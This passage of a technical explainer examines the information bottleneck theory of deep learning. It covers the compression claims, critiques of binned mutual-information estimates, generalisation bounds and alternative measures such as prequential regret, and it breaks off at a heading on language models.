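which is roughly the average number of yes-or-no questions it takes to identify its value. Suppose X is one of eight equally likely photographs, four of cats and four of dogs. Three questions are enough to identify the photograph, so H(X) is 3 bits. The label Y has an entropy of 1 bit.

The mutual information between X and a layer's representation T is the drop in uncertainty about X once we know T:

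I(X;T) = H(X) − H(X|T).

If each pattern of activations in the layer corresponds to two photographs, seeing the activations leaves two candidates, or 1 bit of uncertainty, so I(X;T) is 3 − 1 = 2 bits. Similarly, I(T;Y) is the information the representation gives about the label.

In 1999, Tishby, Pereira and Bialek proposed looking for a representation that minimises

I(X;T) − β·I(T;Y).

They called this trade-off the information bottleneck. The number β sets how much keeping a bit about the label counts relative to discarding a bit about the input. The last column of the table uses β = 2.

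| What the layer distinguishes | I(X;T) | I(T;Y) | I(X;T) − 2·I(T;Y) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every photograph | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Four pairs, each showing one kind of animal | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Cats from dogs | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Indoor from outdoor, with two cats and two dogs in each group | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The best of these representations keeps the label and discards everything else about the photograph. If β were below 1, keeping nothing would be better.

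Each layer of an ordinary network sees the input only through the layer before it. If the first layer produces identical activations for two photographs, no later layer can tell them apart. This is an example of the data processing inequality, which for successive layers T₁, T₂ and so on gives

H(X) ≥ I(X;T₁) ≥ I(X;T₂) ≥ … and I(X;Y) ≥ I(T₁;Y) ≥ I(T₂;Y) ≥ …

Any reversible change to a representation leaves its mutual information with X and Y the same. For instance, multiplying the logits by 10 doesn't affect the information they contain, but it multiplies their Lipschitz constant by 10.

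### The two-phase claim

Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017), in *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, tracked these quantities during training by plotting each layer as a point in the "information plane", with I(X;T) on the horizontal axis and I(T;Y) on the vertical axis.

They reported two phases of training. In the first, which they called fitting, the layers gained information about the label for a few hundred epochs. In the second, which they called compression, the layers lost information about the input over thousands of epochs. They believed compression was largely responsible for the absence of overfitting in deep learning.

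Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby attributed the fall in I(X;T) to the randomness of stochastic gradient descent, which estimates each weight change from a small batch of examples. Early in training, most batches gave changes in similar directions. After about 350 epochs, the differences between batches were much larger than the average change, so the weights moved almost at random among settings with low training error. In their account, this random movement maximises H(X|T), the uncertainty about the input that remains after seeing the layer, and so minimises I(X;T).

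Their main task was small enough to list every possible input. Each input was 12 bits representing 12 points on a sphere, so there were 2¹² = 4,096 patterns. A rule that ignored rotations of the sphere assigned each pattern a label of 0 or 1, with slight randomness. The full input contained about 0.99 bits of information about the label. The networks had fully connected layers that narrowed from 12 units to 2, and most units used the tanh function, whose output lies between −1 and 1. The researchers trained 50 networks from different random starting weights.

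To calculate the information, they divided the range from −1 to 1 into 30 equal bins and replaced each activation with its bin. Two patterns counted as identical in a layer if all their activations fell into the same bins. The input determines the bins, so I(X;T) is the entropy of the binned activations, which is at most 12 bits here. The network did not use the bins in training or prediction.

Even in these experiments, compression did not always help. When a network trained on only 5% of the patterns, the compression phase also removed information about the label. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby thought this looked like overfitting and was largely caused by compression.

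### Networks that do not compress

In *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning* (2019), an updated version of a 2018 conference paper, Saxe, Bansal and colleagues reproduced the two phases with the original code. They then replaced tanh with ReLU and divided the activations into 100 bins. In the ReLU layers, the measured information about the input only went up, and the networks still generalised well. Larger networks trained on handwritten digits showed the same difference between tanh and ReLU.

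They explained the difference with a single unit that computes tanh(wX), where X is normally distributed with variance 1. With 30 bins, the entropy of the output depends on the weight w as follows:

| Weight w | Where the outputs fall | Binned information |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | A few bins around zero | 2.6 bits |
| 1 | Spread over all 30 bins | 4.9 bits |
| 100 | Almost all in the first or last bin | 1.1 bits |

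Weights usually start small and grow during training, so the measured information first rises and then falls. But the unit has not discarded any information, because tanh is reversible and with enough decimal places we could calculate X exactly from the output at any of these weights. The measured information is low at w = 100 because the bins are too wide to separate most of the outputs.

The positive outputs of a ReLU unit have no upper limit, so as the weight grows, they spread over more bins and the measured information keeps rising. Much of this rise also comes from the binning.

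Saxe and colleagues also tested whether compression was linked to generalisation. When they trained tanh networks on 30% of the patterns, the networks compressed but overfitted. They also studied linear networks, which have no activation functions and for which they could calculate the information exactly after assuming some noise. These networks did not compress, yet some generalised well and others overfitted badly.

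The randomness of training did not seem to matter either. When Saxe and colleagues trained tanh networks on the full dataset at every step, which removes the differences between batches, the networks compressed about as much as before. The shift from consistent to inconsistent gradients also occurred in networks that never compressed. Saxe and colleagues also identified a gap in the original argument, because random wandering could maximise the variety of weights across many training runs, but H(X|T) is the uncertainty about the input within one network with fixed weights.

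Their results are consistent with a weaker version of the claim. In one task, 70 of the 100 inputs were irrelevant. A linear network's information about those 70 inputs rose at first and then fell, while its total information about the input did not fall. The loss happened during fitting, with no separate compression phase.

### Why the true value is infinite

The bins were necessary because the quantity they approximate is usually infinite. Suppose a layer outputs T = X + noise, where X has variance 1 and the noise is independent and Gaussian with standard deviation σ. Then

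I(X;T) = ½ log₂(1 + 1/σ²).

With σ = 0.1 this is 3.3 bits, and with σ = 0.01 it is 6.6 bits. Each further tenfold reduction in the noise adds 3.3 bits, so without noise the information is infinite. A noiseless copy of a real number preserves all of its infinitely many digits.

An ordinary trained network has no noise, so with continuous inputs and common activation functions such as tanh, I(X;T) is infinite throughout training. If we count only the inputs in a finite dataset, the information is finite but constant, because different inputs almost always produce at least slightly different activations. For the 4,096 patterns, it is 12 bits. *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (Goldfeld, van den Berg et al., 2018) repeated the original experiment with ever smaller bins, and the curves approached this constant.

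*On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers* (Geiger, 2020) illustrates how bin size affects the information estimate, using 512 data points in four equally common classes. The estimate is 2 bits if each class forms a tight cluster in its own bin, zero if the bins are so wide that all four clusters share one, and 9 bits if the bins are so narrow that every point has its own. Shrinking all the activations has the same effect as widening the bins, so a layer can appear to compress just because its activations get smaller. Methods that add imaginary noise instead of using bins have the same problem, because their estimates depend on the size of the noise.

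Unsurprisingly, then, published results conflict. Of the 20 studies in Geiger's table, five found no compression and nine had mixed results.

### Information as a measure of sensitivity

Once we choose a noise level, the information does measure something about the network. Suppose the layer multiplies its input by a weight, so that T = wX + noise. Then

I(X;T) = ½ log₂(1 + w²/σ²).

With noise of 0.1, a weight of 1 gives 3.3 bits of information, a weight of 0.5 gives 2.4, and a weight of 0.1 gives 0.5. The weight is also the slope of the layer's output, so a less sensitive layer keeps less information.

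In a linear layer with many units and independent inputs of variance 1, each singular value s of the weight matrix, the amount by which the matrix stretches one direction, contributes ½ log₂(1 + s²/σ²) bits of information, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. The sum of the squared singular values is the squared Frobenius norm of the Jacobian, so this norm is related to the information but doesn't determine it. For example, two directions with s = 1 give the same norm as one direction with s = 1.41, but with σ = 0.1 the two directions carry 6.7 bits and the single direction carries 3.8. The information depends more on how many directions have s larger than σ than on how strongly the layer amplifies each one.

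The information in a layer is less closely related to the smoothness of the whole learned function. In a ReLU network, we can multiply one layer's weights and biases by 10 and divide the next layer's weights by 10 without changing the network's output. If the noise stays at 0.1, the information in a layer that originally computed X rises from 3.3 to 6.6 bits. Saxe and colleagues give a similar example of a family of linear networks that all compute the same function, and so generalise identically, but have different amounts of information in their hidden layers.

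A steep function can also keep little information about its input. With noise of 0.1, tanh(100X) keeps only about 1.1 bits, because nearly all its outputs are close to −1 or 1. Low information in a layer like this comes from large flat regions with a sharp transition between them, not from a small Lipschitz constant.

### Compression as clustering

Goldfeld and colleagues added Gaussian noise to every hidden unit, during both training and use, to study compression that was not an artefact of the measurement. The noise made I(X;T) a finite and meaningful property of the network. Moderate noise did little harm to accuracy. A digit classifier made about 50 validation errors without noise and 51 with noise of 0.1, but about 2,200 with noise of 0.5.

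Their simplest example has one tanh unit and four equally likely inputs, −3, −1, 1 and 3. The first three have the same label and the last has a different one. The weight starts at zero, so all four inputs produce the same output and the information is zero. As the weight grows, the outputs move apart. If the noise is small enough to distinguish all four, the information is 2 bits. Further training pushes the three outputs with the same label together near −1. Once they are indistinguishable, the information falls to 0.81 bits, the entropy of the label.

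The same thing happened in a noisy version of the network for the 12-bit task. In its fifth layer, the information rose as the representations spread out, then fell as representations with the same label began to cluster. When Goldfeld and colleagues binned the activations, the entropy of the bins followed the same trend. They concluded that the earlier experiments had measured clustering.

Clustering doesn't require tanh. A version of this network with no activation functions also formed clusters and compressed, unlike the linear networks of Saxe and colleagues. A small network with leaky ReLU units, which slope gently for negative inputs instead of staying flat, could compress too. An ordinary ReLU network showed almost no compression, because some of its activations collected at zero while others spread out without limit.

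Goldfeld and colleagues then changed the training to keep the weight matrices close to orthonormal, which kept most units away from the flat ends of tanh. Compression almost disappeared, and test accuracy was 98%, compared with 97% without the change. Without the change, test loss also began to rise after about 3,200 epochs, while two layers were compressing. The difference in accuracy is small, but the experiment shows that a network can do well on this task without compressing.

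In larger networks, binning often fails to detect clusters. Goldfeld and colleagues used two bins per unit in a convolutional digit classifier without added noise, and the estimate still stayed near its maximum in every layer throughout training. A layer of 128 units has 2¹²⁸ possible combinations of bins, so almost every image gets its own. Yet most single units in that layer did compress, and the representations of images of the same digit had moved closer together than those of different digits. Estimating the information in noisy networks more accurately takes exponentially more samples as the layer gets larger. *Conjugate Learning Theory* (Qi, 2026) still lists estimation in high dimensions as a significant practical problem for the theory.

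### Other ways to calculate the information

*Entropy and mutual information in models of deep neural networks* (Gabrié, Manoel and colleagues, 2018) avoids sampling by using a formula from statistical physics for the entropy of very large layers. The formula requires the weight matrices to behave like independent random ones, a condition that training normally breaks. To preserve it approximately, the paper fixes the directions in which each matrix acts and trains only its singular values. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs then has 1,000 trainable numbers instead of a million.

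This made it possible to study much larger non-linear networks than before, though only on artificial data for which the calculation was feasible. The researchers trained and tested the networks without noise, then assumed a small amount of noise to keep the information finite, a choice they describe as "inevitably somewhat arbitrary". The formula removes most of the estimation error, but the result is still the information in an imagined noisy version of the network. They concluded that in their setting the relationship between compression and generalisation "remains elusive".

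The arbitrary choice disappears if the activations can take only a limited number of values. Lorenzen, Igel and Nielsen (2022), in *Information Bottleneck*, analysed such "quantised" networks, for which the mutual information can be calculated exactly. Suppose 4,096 equally likely inputs fall into 64 equal groups, and all the inputs in a group produce the same activations. The layer then contains log₂ 64 = 6 bits of information about the input, and later layers cannot recover the other 6 bits. The measurement describes what this network actually passes on, but it may not apply to a version with finer rounding, which could produce different activations for some inputs in the same group.

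### A different kind of complexity

*A Generalized Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning* (Westphal, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) replaces I(X;T) with a quantity based on synergy, the information that several inputs give together but not separately. For example, the XOR of two random bits is 1 when they differ and 0 when they are the same. Neither bit alone gives any information about the output, but together they determine it.

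For N inputs, their complexity term is

(1/2N) Σ [I(X₋ᵢ;Q) + I(Xᵢ;Q)],

where Xᵢ is one input, X₋ᵢ is all the others, and Q is a variable that gives more weight to outputs that match the labels. If the network makes no training errors, Q is simply the label. For XOR the complexity is then zero. For a function that just copies X₁ it is half a bit, although both functions keep 1 bit of information about the input. A low value therefore means that the right answer depends on combining many inputs. It doesn't mean that a layer has discarded information.

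With this definition, networks with all five activation functions tested, including ReLU, showed compression, whereas with I(X;T) only the tanh networks did. Image classifiers with up to 110 layers also showed compression. But a fall in the new quantity does not show that I(X;T) falls. The main experiments still estimate information with bins, and those with CIFAR-10 image classifiers first reduce 3,072 pixel values to 50 components.

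Westphal and colleagues argue that synergistic functions generalise better, partly because their outputs share little information with noise in the input, which they take to imply a small Lipschitz constant. XOR is a counterexample to that implication. If X₂ is noise, the output of XOR shares no information with X₂ alone, yet flipping X₂ always flips the output. Their experiments are more encouraging. Across residual networks of eight depths, those that scored higher on a measure of synergy with the random changes used in data augmentation tended to have a smaller generalisation gap (correlation −0.79). Only depth was varied, so something else that changes with depth could explain the correlation.

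### Recovering a layer's input

A more direct approach is to try to reconstruct what went into a layer from what came out. Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026), in *Layer-Wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, did this for convolutional networks, whose layers apply the same filters to many small patches of their input. For each layer, they sampled patches and fitted a linear decoder that reconstructs a patch from the layer's output. Recoverability is the share of the variance that the decoder explains on new images,

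R² = 1 − (mean squared error) / (variance of the patches).

The researchers do not present this as an estimate of mutual information. For a layer with a single input X of variance 1, the two can differ considerably:

| Layer's output | Slope | True I(X;T) | I(X;T) with noise of 0.1 | Linear recoverability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1 | Infinite | 3.3 bits | 1 |
| 0.1X | 0.1 | Infinite | 0.5 bits | 1 |
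| tanh(100X) | 100 at zero, almost 0 elsewhere | Infinite | 1.1 bits | 0.64 |

If a layer's outputs are divided by 10, the decoder can multiply them by 10, so recoverability doesn't have the scaling problem that bins and added noise have. But it depends on the decoder. A linear decoder can recover little more than the sign of X from tanh(100X), although an ideal non-linear one could recover X exactly. Spiridonov and colleagues treat their figures as lower bounds because the more flexible decoders they also tried recovered more from layers with many more inputs than outputs.

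In seven of the nine ImageNet-trained networks tested, recoverability fell from about 1 in the first layer with filters wider than one pixel to between 0.1 and 0.4 in the last such layer. Across architectures, the number of dimensions the patches actually occupied, relative to the number of outputs, predicted this fall more consistently than depth did. For example, four layers of one network each turned 1,152 numbers into 128, but their recoverability ranged from 0.38 to 0.85.

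A layer with far fewer outputs than inputs may lose information even without training. To isolate the effect of training, Spiridonov and colleagues compared each trained layer with a random layer of the same shape that received the same patches. The difference varied across architectures. Giving a random layer the trained layer's singular vectors, the directions its weights pick out, raised recoverability in 11 of 13 models. Giving it the trained singular values instead, which determine how strongly the layer amplifies each direction, tended to lower recoverability. Training therefore seems to have opposing effects on how much of the input a layer preserves.

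## Whether compression tracks generalisation during training

Developers can already check generalisation during training by periodically testing the network on a validation set of labelled examples kept out of training. If the true error is 10%, the error measured on 10,000 such examples is typically within about 0.3 percentage points of it.

To compete with a validation set, a measure of compression must be something developers can estimate from the data they have. It must follow the generalisation gap both across networks and across training steps. It must also either provide information that a validation set does not, or work without the extra labels.

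### Estimates that stop at log₂ N

To get reliable estimates, Nothnagel and Geiger (2026), in *Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks*, studied networks whose fully connected hidden units output only 0 or 1. The information such a layer keeps about the input, I(X;T), is finite and equals the entropy of the layer's patterns of zeros and ones, so no binning is needed. They estimated this entropy by counting how often each pattern occurred in the validation set.

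Even this simple method fails for wide layers. A layer of 20 units has about a million possible patterns, and 10,000 images can produce at most 10,000 of them. If every image gets its own pattern, the estimate is log₂ 10,000 = 13.3 bits, whether the true value is 14 bits or 20. An estimate from N examples cannot exceed log₂ N bits, and near that limit it hardly changes when the layer does.

Nothnagel and Geiger checked this with random bits whose entropy they knew. With 1,000 samples, the estimates became too low once the true entropy reached about seven or eight bits, and they levelled off at log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits. Based on a theoretical result about entropy estimation, Nothnagel and Geiger consider the estimates reliable for layers of up to seven units with 800 examples, and up to ten units with 10,000.

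Many earlier studies measured wider layers. A layer of eight units with 8-bit activations has about 10¹⁹ possible patterns, and the same rule calls for roughly 10³⁵ examples. Lorenzen and colleagues' exact calculations for 8-bit networks settle the question for the 12-bit task, which has only 4,096 possible inputs. But a set of photographs is only a sample, so a figure that is exact for the sample can still be far too low for the whole distribution.

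### Compression in 375 networks

Nothnagel and Geiger ran 125 experiments three times each, for a total of 375 trained networks. They used the 12-bit task, MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, and trained every network for 3,000 epochs. The experiments varied the architecture and the strength of weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at every training step.

They measured compression as the percentage drop from the highest estimate of I(X;T) during training to the average over the last 50 epochs. A drop from 9 bits to 6, for example, is 33% compression. Some compression occurred in every group of experiments, and it was at least 25% in a large majority of the experiments.

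This supports the two-phase claim less strongly than it may seem to. In the training runs that Nothnagel and Geiger plotted, the information fell without first rising. It was highest in the first epoch because random initial weights already give different images different patterns. Their measure also counts a fall that later reverses. In one Fashion-MNIST network, the last hidden layer lost information and then regained it until it had as much as the layer before it.

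To test whether networks with more compressed layers generalised better, they calculated the rank correlation between the information at the end of training and the validation accuracy. A negative correlation means that networks with more compressed layers tended to be more accurate. The table shows the results for the last hidden layer on the three image datasets.

| Networks | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
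|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, with 1,024, 20, 20, 20 and 10 units | −0.76 | −0.36 | – |
| LeNet5, a small convolutional network | −0.57 | −0.29 | −0.64 |
| LeNet5 with layers of 50, 50 and 10 units | – | – | −0.26 |
| LeNet5 with varied layer widths | – | – | 0.49 |
| Fully connected, with 50, 10 and 10 units | 0.38 | 0.77 | – |
| "Bottleneck", with a narrow layer near the end | 0.68 | 0.86 | – |
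| "Hourglass", with a narrow layer in the middle | 0.78 | 0.60 | – |

The values of −0.29 and −0.26 are not statistically significant. On the 12-bit task, the correlation was between 0.50 and 0.60 in all four layers, although two were too wide for reliable estimates. Of the 19 correlations Nothnagel and Geiger report, 12 are significantly positive and four are significantly negative, so compression was associated with lower accuracy more often than with higher accuracy.

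Some of the positive correlations arose because the narrowest networks lost information and accuracy together. The narrow layer in the bottleneck and hourglass networks had between 2 and 10 units, and two units can produce only four patterns, which is not enough to separate ten classes.

### Underfitting also compresses

A layer can lose information because it discards irrelevant details, such as the background of a photograph, or because the network has failed to learn the task. If weight decay is so strong that every image produces the same pattern, I(X;T) is zero and the network is no better than chance. Nothnagel and Geiger suggest that this is why their correlations are inconsistent.

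The sign of the correlation can then depend on which settings the researchers include. Suppose that five increasing settings of weight decay give 8, 7, 6, 5 and 4 bits of information, with accuracies of 50%, 54%, 56%, 54% and 50%. Over the first three settings, overfitting decreases and the correlation is −1. Over the last three, underfitting increases and the correlation is +1. Over all five, the correlation is zero.

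Underfitting does not explain the result for the MNIST networks with a correlation of −0.76, where stronger weight decay raised the information while accuracy fell. Nothnagel and Geiger call this surprising and leave it for future work.

The study also covers only narrow layers in small networks. It compares the information with accuracy at the end of training, not with the generalisation gap, and it does not test whether a change in one during training predicts a change in the other. The results are still a problem for using I(X;T) as a gauge, because a developer would need to look at accuracy to tell whether a layer has discarded irrelevant details or failed to learn the task, and a validation set measures accuracy directly.

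### A bound based on compressed inputs

Correlations can depend on the choice of networks, but a theorem could show that compression limits the generalisation gap whatever the network. Kawaguchi, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *How Does Information Bottleneck Help Deep Learning?*, discuss a conjecture of this kind from 2019. It states that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of n training examples,

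gap ≤ √((2^I + ln(2/δ)) / 2n),

where I stands for I(X;T).

It rests on a counting argument. A layer that keeps I bits has roughly 2^I distinguishable values. In a task with two classes, the later layers assign one of two labels to each value, which they can do in 2^(2^I) ways. Standard bounds for choosing a classifier from a finite set depend on the logarithm of the number of classifiers, which here is about 2^I.

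With n = 50,000 and δ = 0.05, the formula limits the gap to about 0.10, or ten percentage points, if the layer keeps 10 bits. The limit rises to 0.57 at 15 bits and 3.2 at 20 bits, and the last figure is uninformative because an error rate cannot exceed 1. If the formula were right, removing one bit would have nearly the same effect as doubling the training set.

Hafez-Kolahi, Kasaei and Soleymani-Baghshah (2019), in *Do Compressed Representations Generalize Better?*, found a mistake in the counting. A variable with an entropy of H bits takes about H bits to encode on average, but it can have far more than 2^H values if most of them are rare. In their example, which has an entropy of only 1 bit, one input occurs 99% of the time and the other 1% of the probability is spread evenly over more than 2⁹⁰ inputs.

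Suppose the labels of the rare inputs follow no pattern, and a classifier memorises the ones it sees and guesses the rest. Its training error is zero and its test error is about 0.5%. With a million examples, the formula limits the gap to 0.17 percentage points, so it is wrong here even though nothing about the representation was learned. Hafez-Kolahi and colleagues proved a corrected result, in which the number of examples needed for a gap of at most ε is about

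(2^(6H/ε) + log(1/δ)) / ε².

Lowering the entropy H still reduces the number of examples required exponentially, but the exponent is divided by ε, so the number is enormous when ε is small. With H = 2 and ε = 0.01, the exponent is 1,200. Some distributions provably need a number of examples that is exponential in H/ε, so a better analysis could not remove the problem.

### An encoder that memorises

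The formula has a more basic flaw when the representation is learned. The counting argument treats the encoder, the part of the network up to the measured layer, as fixed before the training examples are drawn, but in an ordinary network, training adjusts every layer to those examples.

Hafez-Kolahi and colleagues illustrate the consequence with a task that has two equally common classes. Their encoder outputs the label of each training input and can output anything for other inputs, such as a random 0 or 1. This representation keeps at most 1 bit about the input and contains all the information about the training labels. The training error is zero, but the test error is 50%. With 50,000 examples, the formula would limit the gap between the two errors to 0.75 percentage points.

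The mutual information I(X;T) measures how many distinctions the layer makes between inputs, regardless of how the encoder learned to make them. A compressed representation can therefore come from an encoder that has memorised the whole training set.

Some older theorems do cover learned encoders. *Recognizable Information Bottleneck* (2023) cites two of them as showing that I(X;T) limits the generalisation error. But Hafez-Kolahi and colleagues point out that the constant in both theorems is larger than 1/p, where p is the probability of the rarest possible input. The guarantees therefore become useful only once the training set contains almost every possible input several times, and there are 2⁶⁴ possible black-and-white images of just 8 by 8 pixels.

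### Adding what the encoder has learned

Kawaguchi and colleagues repaired the argument by adding a term for memorisation. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, their bound is

gap ≤ √((I(X;T|Y) + I(φ;S) + 1) / n).

I(X;T|Y) is the information the layer keeps about the input beyond the label. A layer that only distinguishes cats from dogs keeps 1 bit about each photograph, but none beyond the label. I(φ;S) is the information the trained encoder φ gives about the training set S. It is zero if the encoder is fixed in advance.

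The bound grows with the square root of the information instead of exponentially. For a fixed encoder that keeps 20 bits beyond the label, the square-root term is about 0.02 when n = 50,000, whereas the older formula gave 3.2. But an encoder that has memorised 50,000 coin-toss labels holds 50,000 bits about the training set, so the term is about 1 and the bound rightly guarantees nothing.

The bound holds for every layer, so the layer with the smallest sum gives the best guarantee. In the experiments, later layers kept less information about the input, but the encoder leading up to them had more weights and held more information about the training set. Kawaguchi and colleagues stress that controlling this information is one way to control the gap, but that a network can also generalise without doing so.

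The researchers tested the bound's main terms on 540 residual networks trained on CIFAR-10, which varied in architecture, weight decay, batch size, random seed and training subset. These networks have no noise, so they estimated I(X;T) as if noise had been added. They also approximated the distribution of trained weights with Gaussians. The table shows how well each estimate correlated with the generalisation gap.

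| Estimate | Linear correlation, gap in loss | Rank correlation, gap in loss | Linear correlation, gap in error | Rank correlation, gap in error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I(X;T), average over layers | 0.21 | 0.85 | 0.18 | 0.74 |
| I(X;T), lowest layer value | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.56 |
| Information in all the weights about the training set | 0.29 | 0.54 | 0.12 | 0.38 |
| I(X;T\|Y) + I(φ;S), lowest layer value | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.76 | 0.76 |

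The combined measure did best, but it ranked networks by their gap only slightly better than the average of I(X;T) did, at 0.86 compared with 0.85. The added term mainly made the relationship between the measure and the gap closer to a straight line.

In a smaller experiment, the researchers trained 216 networks on a simple two-input task while holding one estimate of I(X;T) nearly constant. Adding the encoder term raised the correlation only from 0.38 to 0.41.

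I(X;T) looks much more useful here than in the study of binary networks, probably in part because the CIFAR-10 correlations include only networks with a training accuracy above 85%. This excludes underfitted networks, in which low information goes with low accuracy. Kawaguchi and colleagues also compared the information with the generalisation gap, which can be small even in an inaccurate network, whereas Nothnagel and Geiger compared it with accuracy.

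### Sliced mutual information

Another way round the estimation problem is to look at the representation through many narrow slices. Sliced mutual information is the average of

I(a·X; b·T)

over random directions a and b. Each term involves only two numbers, the projection of the input onto a and the projection of the representation onto b. The number of examples needed for an estimate therefore does not explode as the layer gets wider. Multiplying the activations by 10 leaves the value unchanged.

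Sliced information also measures something different from ordinary mutual information. Take 100 independent normally distributed inputs, where the label is the sign of the first one. A random projection of all 100 depends only weakly on the first input, so it gives roughly 0.005 bits about the label. If a layer passes on just the first input, every projection of the layer gives the full 1 bit. The layer therefore raises the sliced information about the label roughly 200-fold, while the ordinary mutual information stays at 1 bit.

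A rise like this means the label has become easier to read from the layer, which may well be relevant to generalisation. But a fall in sliced information about the input would not prove that the layer had discarded any information. Sliced information is also easy to estimate, but that is not evidence that it tracks the generalisation gap.

### Information in the weights

The memorising encoder suggests measuring the compression of the network itself instead of its representations. This idea has a sound basis. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (2026) gives the classical argument, which starts from the fact that at most 2^ℓ models have a description of ℓ bits. A model with a true error above ε fits m random examples perfectly with a probability of at most (1 − ε)^m. The chance that any such bad model fits them all is therefore at most

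2^ℓ (1 − ε)^m.

With ℓ = 1,000 and m = 50,000, this is below 5% once ε reaches about 1.4%. So if a perfect fit can be described in only 1,000 bits, its true error is very probably below 1.4%.

A network with a million 32-bit weights takes 32 million bits to store, so the argument gives no guarantee if we count them all. But most of those bits may have nothing to do with the training data. *Emergence of Invariance and Disentanglement in Deep Representations* (2017) therefore applies the bottleneck to the weights, penalising the information they contain about the training set. It connects this penalty to PAC-Bayes bounds, which compare the distribution of trained weights with a distribution chosen before seeing the data.

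*Where is the Information in a Deep Neural Network?* (2019) uses a bound of this kind. For losses between 0 and 1, one version limits the test loss to

2 × (training loss + (KL + ln(1/δ)) / N),

where KL is the divergence between the two distributions and N is the number of examples. If the training loss is 0.02, KL is 2,000 and N is 50,000, the limit is 0.12 with 95% probability.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *PAC-Bayes Information Bottleneck*, built on a related result. For losses between 0 and 1, the expected gap is at most

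√(I(w;S) / 2n),

where I(w;S) is the information that the weights w give about the training set, measured in units of about 1.44 bits. With n = 50,000, a limit of 0.10 allows about 1,440 bits.

Calculating I(w;S) exactly would require knowing how the trained weights vary over all possible training sets. Wang and colleagues assumed that the weights follow Gaussian distributions and derived an approximation that can be computed during training:

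Ĩ = (n/T) Σ (Δw·gₜ)².

Here Δw is the change in the weights from a reference point, gₜ is the gradient of the loss on batch t, and the sum runs over T batches. The estimate is large if the weights have moved far in directions that strongly affect the loss.

Wang and colleagues report that this estimate rises and then falls in networks with linear, tanh, ReLU and sigmoid units, whereas with binned estimates of I(X;T), the two phases depended on the activation function. They also report that the measure accounts for the effects of batch size, network size and noisy labels.

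However, the estimate may fall only because gradients shrink as a network fits its training examples. If every gradient halves while Δw stays the same, the estimate drops by three quarters, even though the unchanged weights contain the same information. The approximation is also only proportional to I(w;S), so substituting it directly into the bound doesn't give a guaranteed limit.

### Prequential regret

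*Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) uses a measure called prequential regret, which avoids estimating mutual information. The measure comes from a method of sending labels as a compressed message.

Alice wants to send Bob the labels of the training images. Both already have the images, the untrained network and the exact training procedure. Sending a label takes −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability the network gives it. That is 3.3 bits for a probability of 10%, 1 bit for 50% and 0.15 bits for 90%, so the message is short if the network predicts the labels well.

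The calculation has four steps.

1. Divide the training set into blocks, and charge the labels of the first block as if every class were equally likely. With ten classes, each label costs 3.3 bits.
2. Train the network on the first block and add up the cost of the labels in the second. Then train on the first two blocks and score the third, and so on to the last block. The total is L_preq.
3. Train on the whole training set and calculate what all the training labels cost under the final network. This is L̂.
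4. Subtract the two to get the regret, R = L_preq − L̂.

If 15,000 labels take 18,000 bits to encode in the block-by-block message and 600 bits under the final network, the regret is 17,400 bits, or 1.16 bits per image.

Each label must be scored before the network has trained on it, so the network has to train on growing parts of the data. If the labels were scored after training, even a network that had memorised random labels would give them probabilities near 100%, and encoding them would take almost no bits. It can't predict random labels it hasn't trained on, so each one takes at least 3.3 bits on average. The regret is therefore high for a network that memorises and low for one that quickly learns a general rule.

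#### What the theory guarantees

Bob never receives the weights, but he can repeat the training once he has the labels, so the message seems to contain a description of the trained network. Yang and colleagues make this precise by proving that the expected regret is at least the expected description length of the weights, under the distribution of weights that training produces. They also show that a description length for the weights limits I(φ;S), the term that Kawaguchi and colleagues added to the information bottleneck.

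The proof assumes that the final network gives the training labels at least as high a probability as an observer could assign using the final weights and knowledge of how training produces them. Nobody can check this assumption directly, and it can fail if the network underfits, or if the network memorises so strongly that the weights almost uniquely identify the labels.

Yang and colleagues also turn the regret into a bound on test error, but it is too loose to be useful here. Their bound for training with random elements includes the length of a description of how the examples are split between the training and test sets. With 50,000 training images, 10,000 test images and no training errors, that term alone raises the bound to an error of about 42% over all 60,000 images. Even a network that got every test image wrong would have an error of only 17%. The evidence for the regret therefore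 comes from the experiments.

#### Correlations with the gap

On CIFAR-10, Yang and colleagues trained 540 residual networks with the same settings as Kawaguchi and colleagues. They varied the depth (56, 83 or 110 layers), weight decay, batch size and random seed, and used five subsets of 15,000 images. Among networks with training accuracy above 85%, the regret had a linear correlation of 0.92 and a rank correlation of 0.88 with both the gap in loss and the gap in error.

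These figures are higher than any in the earlier table, though only slightly for the ranking by loss, where the combined measure reached 0.86. The advantage is clearer for the gap in error. Yang and colleagues took the earlier figures from the published results and did not re-estimate the information in their own networks.

They also trained 99 residual networks on CIFAR-100. One set of experiments varied depth from 18 to 152 layers, another used ten strengths of weight decay, and a third used 20 levels of dropout. The linear correlations were again at least about 0.9. Three networks had negative regret, which can't be a description length. These networks had very strong weight decay and training accuracy below 25%, so they were badly underfitted.

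#### How different is it from a validation set?

Computing the regret doesn't require a separate validation set, but it uses the training set as one. The regret per image is the average loss on images the network has not yet trained on, minus the final training loss. The gap in loss is the average loss on test images, minus the same final training loss. The main difference is that the losses in the regret are measured block by block, on networks trained on less data.

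Yang and colleagues used up to 40 blocks of increasing size, so the last block contains about an eighth of the training images. Its score is the validation loss of a network trained on the other seven eighths, so high correlations with the gap are not surprising. The paper compares the regret with information measures, but comparing it with the loss on the last block would be more revealing. If that loss predicted the gap as well as all the blocks together, the description-length theory would add little in practice.

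The regret has one advantage over an ordinary validation set, because the final network can train on every label. But it takes more computation. With the blocks and training times that Yang and colleagues used, the procedure processes about six times as many images as a single training run on the full dataset.

It also gives one number for a whole sequence of training runs. It can help a developer compare two architectures or two strengths of weight decay, but not decide when to stop training, because it doesn't track the generalisation gap from step to step in an ordinary run.

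### Compression in language models

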